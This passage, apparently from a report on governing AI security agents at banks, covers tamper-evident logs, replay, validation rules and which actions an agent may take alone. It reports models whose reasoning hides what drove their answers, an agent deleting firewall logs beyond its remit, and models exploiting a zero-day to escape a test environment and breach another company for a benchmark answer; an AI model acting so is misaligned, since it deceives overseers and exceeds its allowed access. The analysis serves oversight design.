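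Clocks matter because investigators have to combine records from different firms. According to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025), rules that have applied since 2 March 2026 tie trading clocks to Coordinated Universal Time. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires trading firms to identify the exact point at which a system applies a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review compliance every year. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) allows clocks used for high-frequency trading to differ from the standard by at most 100 microseconds and requires timestamps at least as fine as 0.1 microseconds. For voice trading, one second is enough.

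A security agent that takes four minutes to isolate a server needs a clock that agrees with those of the server, the firewall and the vendor, but it does not need microsecond precision. If the vendor's clock runs five minutes slow, the isolation may appear to come before the logins that prompted it. The rule about specifying the point at which an event is timestamped is also useful, since "02:14" could be when the model answered, when the command left the agent or when the server lost its connection.

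The traceable algorithm, the approved software change and the visible correction carry over to security with little adjustment, but the order form does not. A trade's price, quantity and instrument fit into standard fields, while a security decision may rest on pages of logs and text that the agent chose to read. The European Commission notes that investment firms and trading venues must both keep order records for five years, so an investigator can compare them. No trading venue keeps a matching record of what the bank's agent does, so the bank has to find independent records elsewhere.

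### How to show that someone changed a log

DORA and MiFID II require firms to protect records from alteration. A hash chain is a common technique for detecting changes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data of any length. In the chain, each new entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint, so a change to one entry affects all the later fingerprints.

A toy version of the fingerprint chain can be checked by hand. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry's time written as a number, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

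| Entry | Calculation | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent raises alert at 02:10 | 0 × 7 + 210 = 210 | 210 |
| 2. Agent isolates server at 02:14 | 210 × 7 + 214 = 1,684 | 684 |
| 3. Agent installs patch at 02:44 | 684 × 7 + 244 = 5,032 | 032 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry to 02:11 to make the response look faster. An auditor who recalculates its fingerprint gets 681 (210 × 7 + 211 = 1,681), which does not match the stored 684. If the forger replaces 684 with 681, the third entry no longer matches, because its recalculated fingerprint is 011 (681 × 7 + 244 = 5,011) and the log still holds 032. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint.

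Real systems fingerprint the whole entry with a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, whereas the toy rule is easy to cheat. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, also gives each row a sequence number. Its checker recalculates the chain from the start and reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous row or a changed row.

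A forger who controls the whole log can still rewrite it from the second entry onwards and end with 011. The auditor will notice only if someone else has kept a copy of 032. Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. The audit log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype that filters what a screen-sharing assistant receives, detects changed and reordered entries but not the removal of the last ones. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party exposes both kinds of tampering, at least for entries made before the last copy was sent.

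The outside party could be a trusted timestamping service or a log that anyone can check. Some designs use a blockchain, which is probably unnecessary for a bank that already has auditors and a regulator. The main concern is who controls the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the same organisation may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

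None of this shows that the log was complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28. The chain protects whatever the software writes down, and an unrecorded action leaves the chain intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which records agents' activity in a tamper-evident form, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

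*Mandato* makes the more optimistic claim that auditors can verify that a record is complete without trusting the operator. This can hold for actions that pass through its checkpoint. If the agent can reach the server another way, the checkpoint's log may be a complete record of those actions and still omit the server's isolation.

The bank should therefore put the recorder on the path between the agent and the systems it controls, and deny the agent permission to edit the log. Auditors can then compare the recorder's entries with the logs of the server, the firewall and the system that manages accounts. If the firewall's log shows a disconnection with no matching decision, either the recorder failed or something bypassed it. For dismissed alerts, auditors must instead compare the alerts that the monitoring software raised with the decisions on file.

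### Why rerunning the decision may not settle it

With a complete record, an auditor might try to replay the decision by giving the same model the same input. This works for software with fixed rules, such as *PerceptFence*, which gives identical results whenever the input and the policy are the same. But a language model may give different results, because it usually picks each piece of its answer at random from a set of likely continuations. It may isolate the server on one run and ask for help on the next. Turning the randomness off reduces this variation but does not always remove it, because small differences in how the developer's computers group and process requests can change a close choice.

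A single replay therefore proves little. If 97 of 100 replays lead to isolation, the agent's decision was typical for that model. If only 40 do, the haulage company's wages depended largely on chance, and the bank would want to know that even if the intruder was real.

A replay must also use the same model that made the original decision. A vendor may switch to a newer model without changing the product's name, or the developer may adjust the model or its safeguards without telling the bank. An auditor who then reruns the decision is testing a different system. The bank can ask for exact version identifiers, notice of changes and continued access to old versions for a fixed time. A mid-sized bank may not get all three. Identifiers are the minimum, because without them the bank can't tell when a replay is invalid.

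The systems that the agent queried also change. By the next morning, the server has been patched, the vulnerability database has new entries and the suspicious session has ended. An agent that repeats its queries will get different replies, so the record has to include the original replies as well as the commands. Even then, a replay can diverge from the original run if the model sends a new query, because the record has no reply to it.

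### A record is not an explanation

A decision record shows what went into the model, what came out and what followed. An explanation is a claim about why that input produced that output. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Auditors should keep this text, but researchers have to test whether it describes the real cause of the answer.

The usual test adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model picks C with the hint but not without it, the hint probably changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of such cases in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

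*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found rates as low as 25%. A companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and six types of hint. It reports a much higher overall rate, but the figure depends on the scoring method. The rate was 69.7% with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword matching and other language models. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to someone's opinion and by 33 points on hints designed to test consistency.

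That disagreement makes it hard to rely on any single faithfulness rate, but the pattern across hints is more useful. In every model family, models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving broken rules. *Lie to Me* also found that the reasoning text often mentioned a hint that the final answer left out. The agent's summary for the morning shift is therefore weaker evidence than its full reasoning. Some developers, however, give customers only a summary of that reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also describes a 2026 experiment that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning as if they were still undecided.

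These experiments used test questions with planted hints, which are very different from server logs, and newer models may do better. But a security agent's inputs could also contain a hint, such as a support ticket saying that the head of IT already suspects the administrator. The agent's reasoning could cite the unfamiliar address and the vulnerability, both true, without mentioning the ticket that changed its decision.

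Auditors can use the agent's stated reasoning as a lead, but they can't rule the ticket out just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. A better check is to rerun the decision many times with and without the ticket, on the same model version, and compare how often the agent isolates the server. This can show that the ticket affects the model's decisions in such cases, though it cannot prove what happened in the run that delayed the wages. These experiments are part of the wider testing of the agent, and they are possible only if the record contains the full input.

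### Objections to keeping so much

Storage is unlikely to stop a busy bank from recording every alert an AI agent dismisses, even though its monitoring software may raise thousands a day. If the agent handled 20,000 alerts a day and each record took 50 kilobytes, five years of records would take up about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Some investigations would need far more space, but the record can point to logs the bank already keeps, provided those logs are kept as long as the record. Trading venues already handle greater volumes, sometimes several thousand orders a second. The effect on speed is less certain, because *Agent Flight Recorder* gives its figure of less than a millisecond added per event only as a design goal. The main constraint is a shortage of people to read the records, so reviewers will have to take samples.

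Privacy is a more serious objection. The records will show where the administrator logs in from and when she works, and some will contain customers' messages or account details. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention, but the bank still needs a reason under data protection law to keep personal data longer. It can keep the sensitive parts for less time than the rest of the record. *PerceptFence* stores details of each decision but leaves out the raw text from the screen. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content and later makes it unrecoverable, but keeps the fingerprints and outcomes so that the chain can still be verified.

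*Mandato* replaces sensitive values with fingerprints, which let the bank prove later what an original value was if it still has that value elsewhere. Someone could work out a short account number by fingerprinting every possible number until one matches, but adding a secret random value before taking the fingerprint prevents this.

All these methods limit what an auditor can check. Once the content is gone, the auditor can confirm from the record that the agent dismissed an alert at 1:35 but cannot judge whether the dismissal was reasonable. The bank could, for example, keep the full input for one year and the rest of the record for five, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone disputes a decision or suspects an intrusion.

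The records may also help an intruder, because they list vulnerable servers, show which alerts the agent tends to dismiss and reveal what the bank's defences cannot detect. Ordinary security logs already hold some of this, but a decision record puts it in one place and adds the agent's reasons. The bank should keep the records away from the network that the agent defends, encrypt them, restrict who can read them and log each time someone does. DORA already requires protection against unauthorised access. The timestamping service or the regulator can hold only the fingerprints, so outside checks need not spread the contents.

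The vendor's copy may be the greater danger, because a vendor that stores full decision records for 50 banks holds details of the weak points of every bank, and one break-in could expose them all. Each bank can reduce that risk by holding its own encryption keys and releasing individual records only when the vendor needs them to investigate a fault. The vendor will then find it harder to spot an error that affects all its customers, unless the banks agree to share at least the model version, the type of decision and the outcome.

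## Testing and independent review of security AI

A decision record lets the bank reconstruct what the agent did on one night. To decide whether to keep the agent, the bank also needs testing to show how often the agent is right and what happens when it is wrong. Vendors use "tested" to mean several different things.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | Question | Who performs it | What it can conclude |
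|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the system do under set conditions? | The developer, a government body such as AISI, or a testing company | How the system performed under those conditions |
| Validation | Does it work well enough for this use? | People at the deploying firm who did not build the system, or outsiders they hire | Whether it suits this use, within stated limits, until something important changes |
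| Audit | Did the system and the controls around it meet stated criteria? | Internal audit, an outside auditor or a supervisor | Whether they met those criteria over a past period |
| Certification | Does a product or organisation meet a published standard? | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | Whether it met the standard when the body examined it |

AISI's Zero Energy runs were evaluations. They did not test whether an agent built on either OpenAI model would avoid acting against an innocent administrator, which validation would test. An audit might find that the bank validated the agent and followed its own procedures, even if those procedures were poor.

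Certificates are easy to misread as proof that a product works. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers a company's procedures for tasks such as assessing risk and assigning responsibility, so a certified vendor can still sell an agent that isolates the wrong server.

### How American supervisors want banks to check models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans and estimate losses, and bank supervisors have a developed method for checking these models. In the United States, the main text was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from 2011. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

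How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends mainly on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that manages financial risk or helps meet a regulatory requirement usually counts as riskier. The agencies separately consider a model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weaknesses in its data. Even a sound, accurate model can be a high risk if the bank misapplies it.

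Validation then has three components:

- Conceptual soundness: validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, and the evidence from testing during development. If they cannot usefully examine the theory behind a model, they can compare it with other models or use tools that help interpret its output.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's output with what actually happened. Back-testing, which runs a model on past data with known results, is one form of this.
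- Ongoing monitoring: the bank keeps checking whether the model still works as its customers, products, data and markets change.

Testing and independent review rely on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can get the model changed. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on what they find. Internal audit generally checks whether their work is rigorous rather than repeating it.

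SR 26-2 is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new text lets the frequency vary with the model and its use. The agencies also now hold that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the validators' position in the organisation. A bank may use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, provided it considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

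For models bought from a vendor, the agencies accept that a bank may never see the code, data or method, but the same principles apply. The bank should still try to understand the design, the development data and the performance. It should also monitor results itself, and document and justify any adjustments it makes to suit its own business.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

Footnote 3 of the guidance says generative and agentic AI models are new and fast-changing, and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The bank's agent is both generative and agentic. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

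Under the guidance, a conventional statistical detector that gives each login a risk score probably counts as a model. The agent that reads the score and disconnects the payment server is excluded, although it can do far more damage than the detector. The guidance also excludes fixed rule-based processes, so a firewall rule does not count as a model either.

The second limit is that SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Under footnote 1, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it might have little relevance to a mid-sized American bank, even for its ordinary models.

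Footnote 1 may now carry less weight. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on the formal warnings that examiners give banks, as part of an effort to concentrate on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make such warnings harder to issue. She argues that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled threats. Her concern is reasonable for security agents in particular, because weak testing may look like a minor fault until the agent fails.

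American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* warns firms against reading the footnote as permission, arguing that other rules still govern what banks do with AI's output. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* puts more emphasis on the gap in the guidance, which leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI largely by themselves.

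The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Such a request imposes no requirements, but it usually comes before a decision on whether to regulate.

### What examiners asked in 2026

Examiners did not wait for new guidance. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about:

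- vendors, and the subcontractors behind them
- protection of client data
- kill switches, which stop an automated system at once
- human oversight and other limits on the AI
- contingency plans in case the AI fails

These are sensible questions, but they mostly establish whether a control exists. None of the reported ones asks how often the AI is wrong.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", a term that covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier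 than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By that standard, the bank's agent would rank as high risk because of what it can disconnect.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that, under the OCC's framework, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Nearly every suggestion is worded as a "may" or a "could", and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. However, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

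*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners to use. States supervise about 79% of American banks, so a smaller bank may face these questions before the OCC's.

### Britain and Singapore

The Bank of England's SS1/23, a supervisory statement published in 2023 and in effect since May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The American definition of a model requires quantitative estimates as output, while the British one also includes qualitative output. An instruction to isolate a server could therefore count as model output, and SS1/23 as published makes no exception for generative AI. The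 Bank of England also expects each bank to put a named senior manager in charge of its model risk framework.

SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A mid-sized bank may well use the standard formulas and so fall outside it. This scope made sense when the worry was a faulty estimate of loan losses, but whether a bank uses its own capital models has little to do with how much harm a security agent can cause.

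Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that fit the agent more closely. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI, and explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and judge how much each use matters by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Controls would cover the system throughout its life, from data and testing to monitoring and changes.

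| Text | Covers generative and agentic AI? | Which firms? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | No enforceable standards |
| OCC framework | Yes, mainly these | Banks that the OCC supervises | Aid for examiners; no expectations of banks |
| SS1/23 | Yes, if the system meets the definition of a model | UK banks with approved internal capital models | Supervisory expectations |
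| Singapore's proposal | Yes | All financial institutions there | Guidelines |

An organization's reliance on an AI system is the most useful addition for security. If two banks run the same agent but only one still has staff watching at night, the other should test more because it relies more on the agent, even though the agent is no more complex.

### Validating the bank's agent

The bank can still apply the method of SR 26-2 to the agent, even though SR 26-2 does not cover it. The agent is clearly material because it can interrupt payments. The validators would start with a statement of purpose, such as "detect and contain intruders on office computers and internal servers". To write this statement, someone would have to decide whether it covers the payment server.

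Reviewing an agent's conceptual soundness can reveal a problem before anyone runs a test. The agent had to tell a thief from an administrator working in a hotel. If it could not check travel bookings or call the administrator, it lacked the information to distinguish them, and a more capable model would not have solved the problem. Validators should also compare the agent with a simpler alternative, such as a fixed rule that isolates any vulnerable server after an administrator logs in from a new address. If the agent performs no better than that rule, the bank gains nothing by accepting an unpredictable system.

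Outcomes analysis requires cases where the truth is known. A mid-sized bank has few real intrusions to draw on, but it can stage cases on a copy of its network. Half of these should be innocent events that look suspicious, such as the hotel login, a supplier's late-night maintenance, or a new employee mistyping a password nine times. Testers should run each case many times because, as with replays of a past decision, a single run proves little.

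The validators should also test the agent with hostile text, such as a support ticket with hidden instructions to ignore an account. They should repeat a core set of tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the bank changes the agent's instructions or permissions.

Finding people who can provide effective challenge is harder. The bank's model validators know credit risk, and those who understand intrusions work for the head of security, who chose the product. An outside testing firm can supply the expertise and some independence, but it has no authority to delay a rollout. Its report therefore has to go to someone senior outside the security team who has the power to act on it.

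SR 26-2 also tells banks to consider their models together. If the security agent, the fraud detector and the customer chatbot all run on one developer's model, the same weakness could appear in all three at once, and separate validation reports would not show that shared risk.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank's monitoring software examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. If it detects 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will produce 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

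| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alerts | 99 | about 1,000 |
| No alert | 1 | about 998,900 |

If security software checks a million events, 100 of which are attacks, and it detects 99% of the attacks but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, it raises about 1,099 alerts. Only 99 of them, or about 9%, are real. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate problem to intrusion detection in 1999. Detecting every attack would raise the share of real alerts only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about half.

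A single accuracy figure can be very misleading about how well the agent sorts those 1,099 alerts. An agent that dismissed every alert would be right 91% of the time and would stop no attacks. The bank should ask the vendor how often the agent dismisses a real attack and, separately, how often it acts on a harmless event. If the agent dismisses 2% of real attacks and acts on 5% of false alarms, it will miss about two attacks and intervene needlessly about 50 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the interventions are. Fifty extra password checks a day would annoy people, but the bank could not stay open if the agent isolated 50 servers a day.

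These rates usually come from the vendor's tests on other firms' data. The share of the bank's events that are malicious is also uncertain, because the bank only knows about the attacks that somebody found. If there are actually 10 malicious events a day rather than 100, only about 1% of alerts are real.

### What 300 correct decisions can show

Suppose reviewers check 300 decisions chosen at random and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. When reviewers find no errors, dividing three by the number of decisions checked gives an approximation of this upper limit.

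At 1,099 alerts a day, a 1% ceiling on the error rate allows 11 errors a day, and all 11 could be missed attacks. A random sample of 300 alerts would contain only about 27 real attacks. Even if the agent handled all 27 correctly, reviewers could conclude only that it misses no more than about one real attack in ten.

Sampling only the dismissed alerts is not enough either. At the error rates above, the agent dismisses about 950 alerts a day, two of which are real attacks. A sample of 300 dismissals spread over several months would have a slightly better than even chance of containing no missed attacks. Lowering the upper bound on the share of dismissals that are missed attacks to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews, none of which finds a missed attack. At ten minutes per review, this would require 500 hours of skilled work.

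Mixing staged attacks into the agent's ordinary work is a better use of the reviewers' time. If the agent catches all 300 staged attacks, the bank can estimate that it misses at most about 1% of similar attacks. The reviewers can also sample more heavily where mistakes do the most harm, such as dismissals on payment systems. They should judge each case before they see what the agent decided, or they will tend to agree with it.

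### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations assume that attacks arrive at random from a fixed pool. That is roughly true of loan defaults, but intruders choose their methods. Suppose the agent misses 1% of attacks in testing because it trusts logins through one supplier. An intruder who discovers this will use that route every time, and the agent will miss close to 100% of that intruder's attacks. An attacker who has access to the same commercial agent can test attacks against it in private until one works.

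Attackers can also change the base rate by setting off thousands of harmless alerts. These can hide the alert that matters, or cause the agent to isolate machines until the bank turns the agent off.

The figures are also less reliable for rare attacks. The most damaging intrusion may come once in five years and use a vulnerability nobody has seen. It will not be in last month's sample or in the staged cases, because nobody knew to stage it. An average over thousands of routine alerts is poor evidence of whether the system would catch it.

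Testing should therefore include a team that attacks a copy of the bank's network, sees how the agent responds and changes its approach. DORA already requires the larger EU financial firms that supervisors select to undergo this kind of test, called threat-led penetration testing, at least every three years. The agent's model changes more often than that, so the bank could repeat a smaller version of the test after each update, using a frontier model to do much of the attacking cheaply. If the team fails to get in, the bank learns only that this team could not do so in the time it had.

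### Can a bank validate a model it cannot inspect?

Some critics think validation is the wrong approach for general-purpose models. Validators need a specific purpose to test against, which these models lack, and are supposed to examine design and data, which developers mostly keep secret. Because the input can be any text, a bank that tests 500 scenarios has covered almost none of the possibilities, and an attacker can write one it didn't test. The results may also no longer apply once the developer updates the model. Researchers have found that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. On this view, asking a mid-sized bank for a validation report produces paperwork and shifts responsibility away from the developer, the only company that could find the fault.

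The bank has to validate only one use of the model, which is a smaller problem than the one the critics rightly raise about the model itself. The agent can receive unlimited text, but it can take only a limited set of actions. If its permissions let it do nothing except isolate any of 200 servers, the validators can work out what would happen if it isolated each one at the worst moment, without knowing anything about the training data. This is close to the OCC's idea of classifying systems by their consequences.

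A customer can test its own use of a security AI, but some questions are hard for any single customer to answer. A bank, for example, cannot easily find out how well the model resists new kinds of hidden instruction, or what the developer changed in the last update. Developers' reports help because developers know their models best and can test them before release. But developers also choose which tests to run and publish, and they have a product to sell. Their reports usually describe the model itself, not a vendor's agent with that vendor's connections and instructions, so a good result may not carry over to the agent.

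Independent auditors with proper access could fill part of the gap. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings, or retrain it to see what behaviour emerges, can find faults that questioning misses. They can use documents about how the developer built and tested the model to decide where to look. One thorough audit could also serve every bank that uses the model, so 50 banks would not each have to repeat the same shallow tests.

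Requiring such audits raises several problems. If the developer picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as Arthur Andersen was with Enron while earning consulting fees from it. There is no settled standard for how reliable a security agent should be, so auditors would lack criteria to audit against. Giving outsiders access to the model's parameters creates another way to steal them, although auditors could work on the developer's premises. Audits could also delay updates. None of these problems seems serious enough to rule out audits. Supervisors could appoint the auditors, or a levy on developers could pay them, and a rule could specify which updates need a fresh audit and which need only notification.

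Banks can get some of this without waiting for a law. The technical rules under DORA let several banks pool their audits of a shared supplier, which gives mid-sized banks leverage that none has alone. Banks may also use third-party certificates, but for critical functions they may not rely on these alone over time. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) opened a consultation in September on how banks should manage suppliers. The consultation is a natural place to settle what access banks should seek.

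Until such audits exist, the bank's validators will have to sign reports with large gaps. They can at least list what they could not check, such as the training data or the effect of the latest update. When a bank needs a model before validation is complete, SR 26-2 suggests limiting the model's use, and the same remedy fits here. If nobody can establish how often the agent wrongly isolates a payment server, the bank has good reason not to let it isolate one without human approval.

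## Which remedial actions an AI system may take on its own

The bank can require human approval to isolate a payment server and still let the agent take other actions on its own. If the agent had to wake an engineer before blocking each suspicious address, the bank would gain little from running it at night. The bank should choose which actions to hand over based more on the consequences of a mistake than on how capable the agent is.

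### Authority and permission

An AI system has authority to act when someone entitled to decide has allowed it to take a certain kind of action, on certain targets and under certain conditions. Its permissions are what the software technically lets it do, and they are often much wider. ASD and its partners give a hypothetical example. An organisation gives an agent write access to files on all its computers so that the agent can install patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the organisation meant it only to install patches.

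The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In security work, the bank also has to consider how quickly an action must happen to be useful.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake? | How soon must it happen? | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Yes, in seconds | Everyone who shares the address | Seconds | Agent acts alone; the block expires by itself |
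| Disable an employee's account | Yes, in minutes | One person, or a whole team if the account is shared | Seconds to minutes | Agent acts alone, but never on the last working administrator account |
| Isolate a server | Usually, if a management connection survives | Everyone who uses the service | Minutes | Depends on the server |
| Install a patch or change code | Sometimes | Everyone who uses the software | Hours, or longer once the bank has contained the threat | A person approves, unless the bank has tested the change and can roll it back |
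| Act on another party's machine | Often not | Outsiders who never agreed to it | Rarely the bank's decision | Never alone |

Even the mildest action can affect more people than expected. A mobile network may put thousands of customers behind one IP address, so a block meant for one thief can lock out all of them. The consequences of an action can also remain after it is reversed. Staff easily reconnected the payment server, but the drivers' wages were still late.

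The last row needs a firmer rule than the others. The agent might trace the suspicious logins to a hijacked computer at a small clinic and be able to delete the intruder's software there. Entering that computer without the clinic's consent is a crime in many countries, even with good intentions, and the agent can't determine what else the computer is doing. Telling the agent to stay out may not be enough. In July 2026, ASD described an OpenAI test in which models running without their usual safeguards were meant to solve a benchmark inside a closed environment. The models found a zero-day in software that OpenAI hosted, used it to reach the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to get the solution. The bank should therefore block its agent's access to outside machines at the network level.

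### When a person decides

A person can approve each action after looking at the case. Alternatively, a person can approve a class of actions in advance (pre-authorisation), such as isolating any office laptop that shows signs of ransomware, and the agent then judges whether a case belongs to the class. People can also review actions afterwards and reverse the bad ones. Review works well as a follow-up to pre-authorisation but is a poor substitute for it, because an agent subject only to later review in effect decides for itself what it may do.

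ASD and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. This makes sense because an agent that underestimates an action's danger will also underestimate the need to ask. ASD and its partners want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. A bank could argue that pre-authorising a type of action counts as prior approval, but the guidance describes checkpoints in the agent's workflow, which suggests that a person must approve each high-impact action individually.

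The AI Act is less demanding on this point. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, is another high-risk duty that probably doesn't bind the bank's agent, but it usefully describes what oversight involves. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse what it does. They must also be able to stop it in a way that leaves it "in a safe state". How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context. Remote biometric identification is the only case in which Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Two competent people must do so separately, with exceptions for policing and border control.

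Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Nominal approval makes this bias worse. If one analyst were on duty around the clock and had to approve the agent's handling of each of the 1,099 daily alerts in the earlier example, each alert would get about 79 seconds. The analyst could read the agent's summary and click "approve" in that time, but could not find out whether an administrator is staying in a hotel. If the agent is usually right, the analyst would soon learn that approving without checking is usually safe. The bank would then have a named person approving every decision but exercising very little judgement.

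The bank can test how well its analysts review recommendations by planting some wrong ones and counting how many the analysts reject. If they reject almost none, the bank should ask them for far fewer approvals and give them more time for each.

### When isolation is worth its cost

Isolating a server costs money whether or not there is an intruder, and it pays off only if there is one. Suppose that isolating an internal records server costs $200,000 in lost work and averts a $5 million breach when the alert is real. If the probability that the alert is real is *p*, isolation saves *p* × $5 million on average. The bank should act when this exceeds the cost:

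*p* > $200,000 / $5,000,000 = 4%

If isolating the payment server costs $2 million and averts the same breach, the threshold rises to 40%.

These thresholds assume that every real alert would otherwise become a $5 million breach, but most malicious events would not. If only one real alert in ten would become such a breach, an alert would need to be at least 40% likely to be real before the agent isolated even the records server. The $2 million should also include what customers such as the haulage company lose, whether or not the bank has to compensate them.

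The choice is rarely just between isolating a server and doing nothing, because the agent can also call someone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the alert is real, and that half of real intruders finish the job before an engineer answers. The engineer then judges the case correctly and isolates the server only if there is an intruder. Ignoring the cost of the engineer's time, the average costs are:

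| | Isolate at once | Ask an engineer | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records server | $200,000 | $540,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payment server | $2,000,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

The middle column is 20% of the isolation cost plus $2.5 million, the average loss from real intruders who finish before the engineer answers. For the records server, isolating at once is cheapest whenever the probability of a real intrusion is above about 7%. The agent doesn't need a precise estimate to tell that the probability is above 7%, and isolating the server by mistake costs relatively little, so the bank can reasonably pre-authorise the action.

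For the payment server, asking an engineer is cheapest up to about a 44% chance that the alert is real. Above that, the bank should in theory let the agent act at once there too, but it would have to trust the agent's estimate. If the agent reports 60% for alerts that are real only 30% of the time, it will make expensive mistakes while appearing to follow the rule. The bank has too few known intrusions to check those estimates well, so for now an engineer should decide. The engineer also has to answer quickly, because if 60% of intruders finished first, asking would cost as much as doing nothing.

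Limiting how long the agent may isolate the server could improve the choice further. For example, the bank could pre-authorise 15 minutes of isolation and require a person to extend it. The payment server was offline for nearly five hours that night, so if the $2 million cost built up evenly, the first 15 minutes would cost about $105,000. But if the overnight payments have a cut-off at 2:30, much of the cost could fall within those 15 minutes. The bank also has to decide in advance what happens if the time runs out and nobody has answered.

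### Limits borrowed from algorithmic trading

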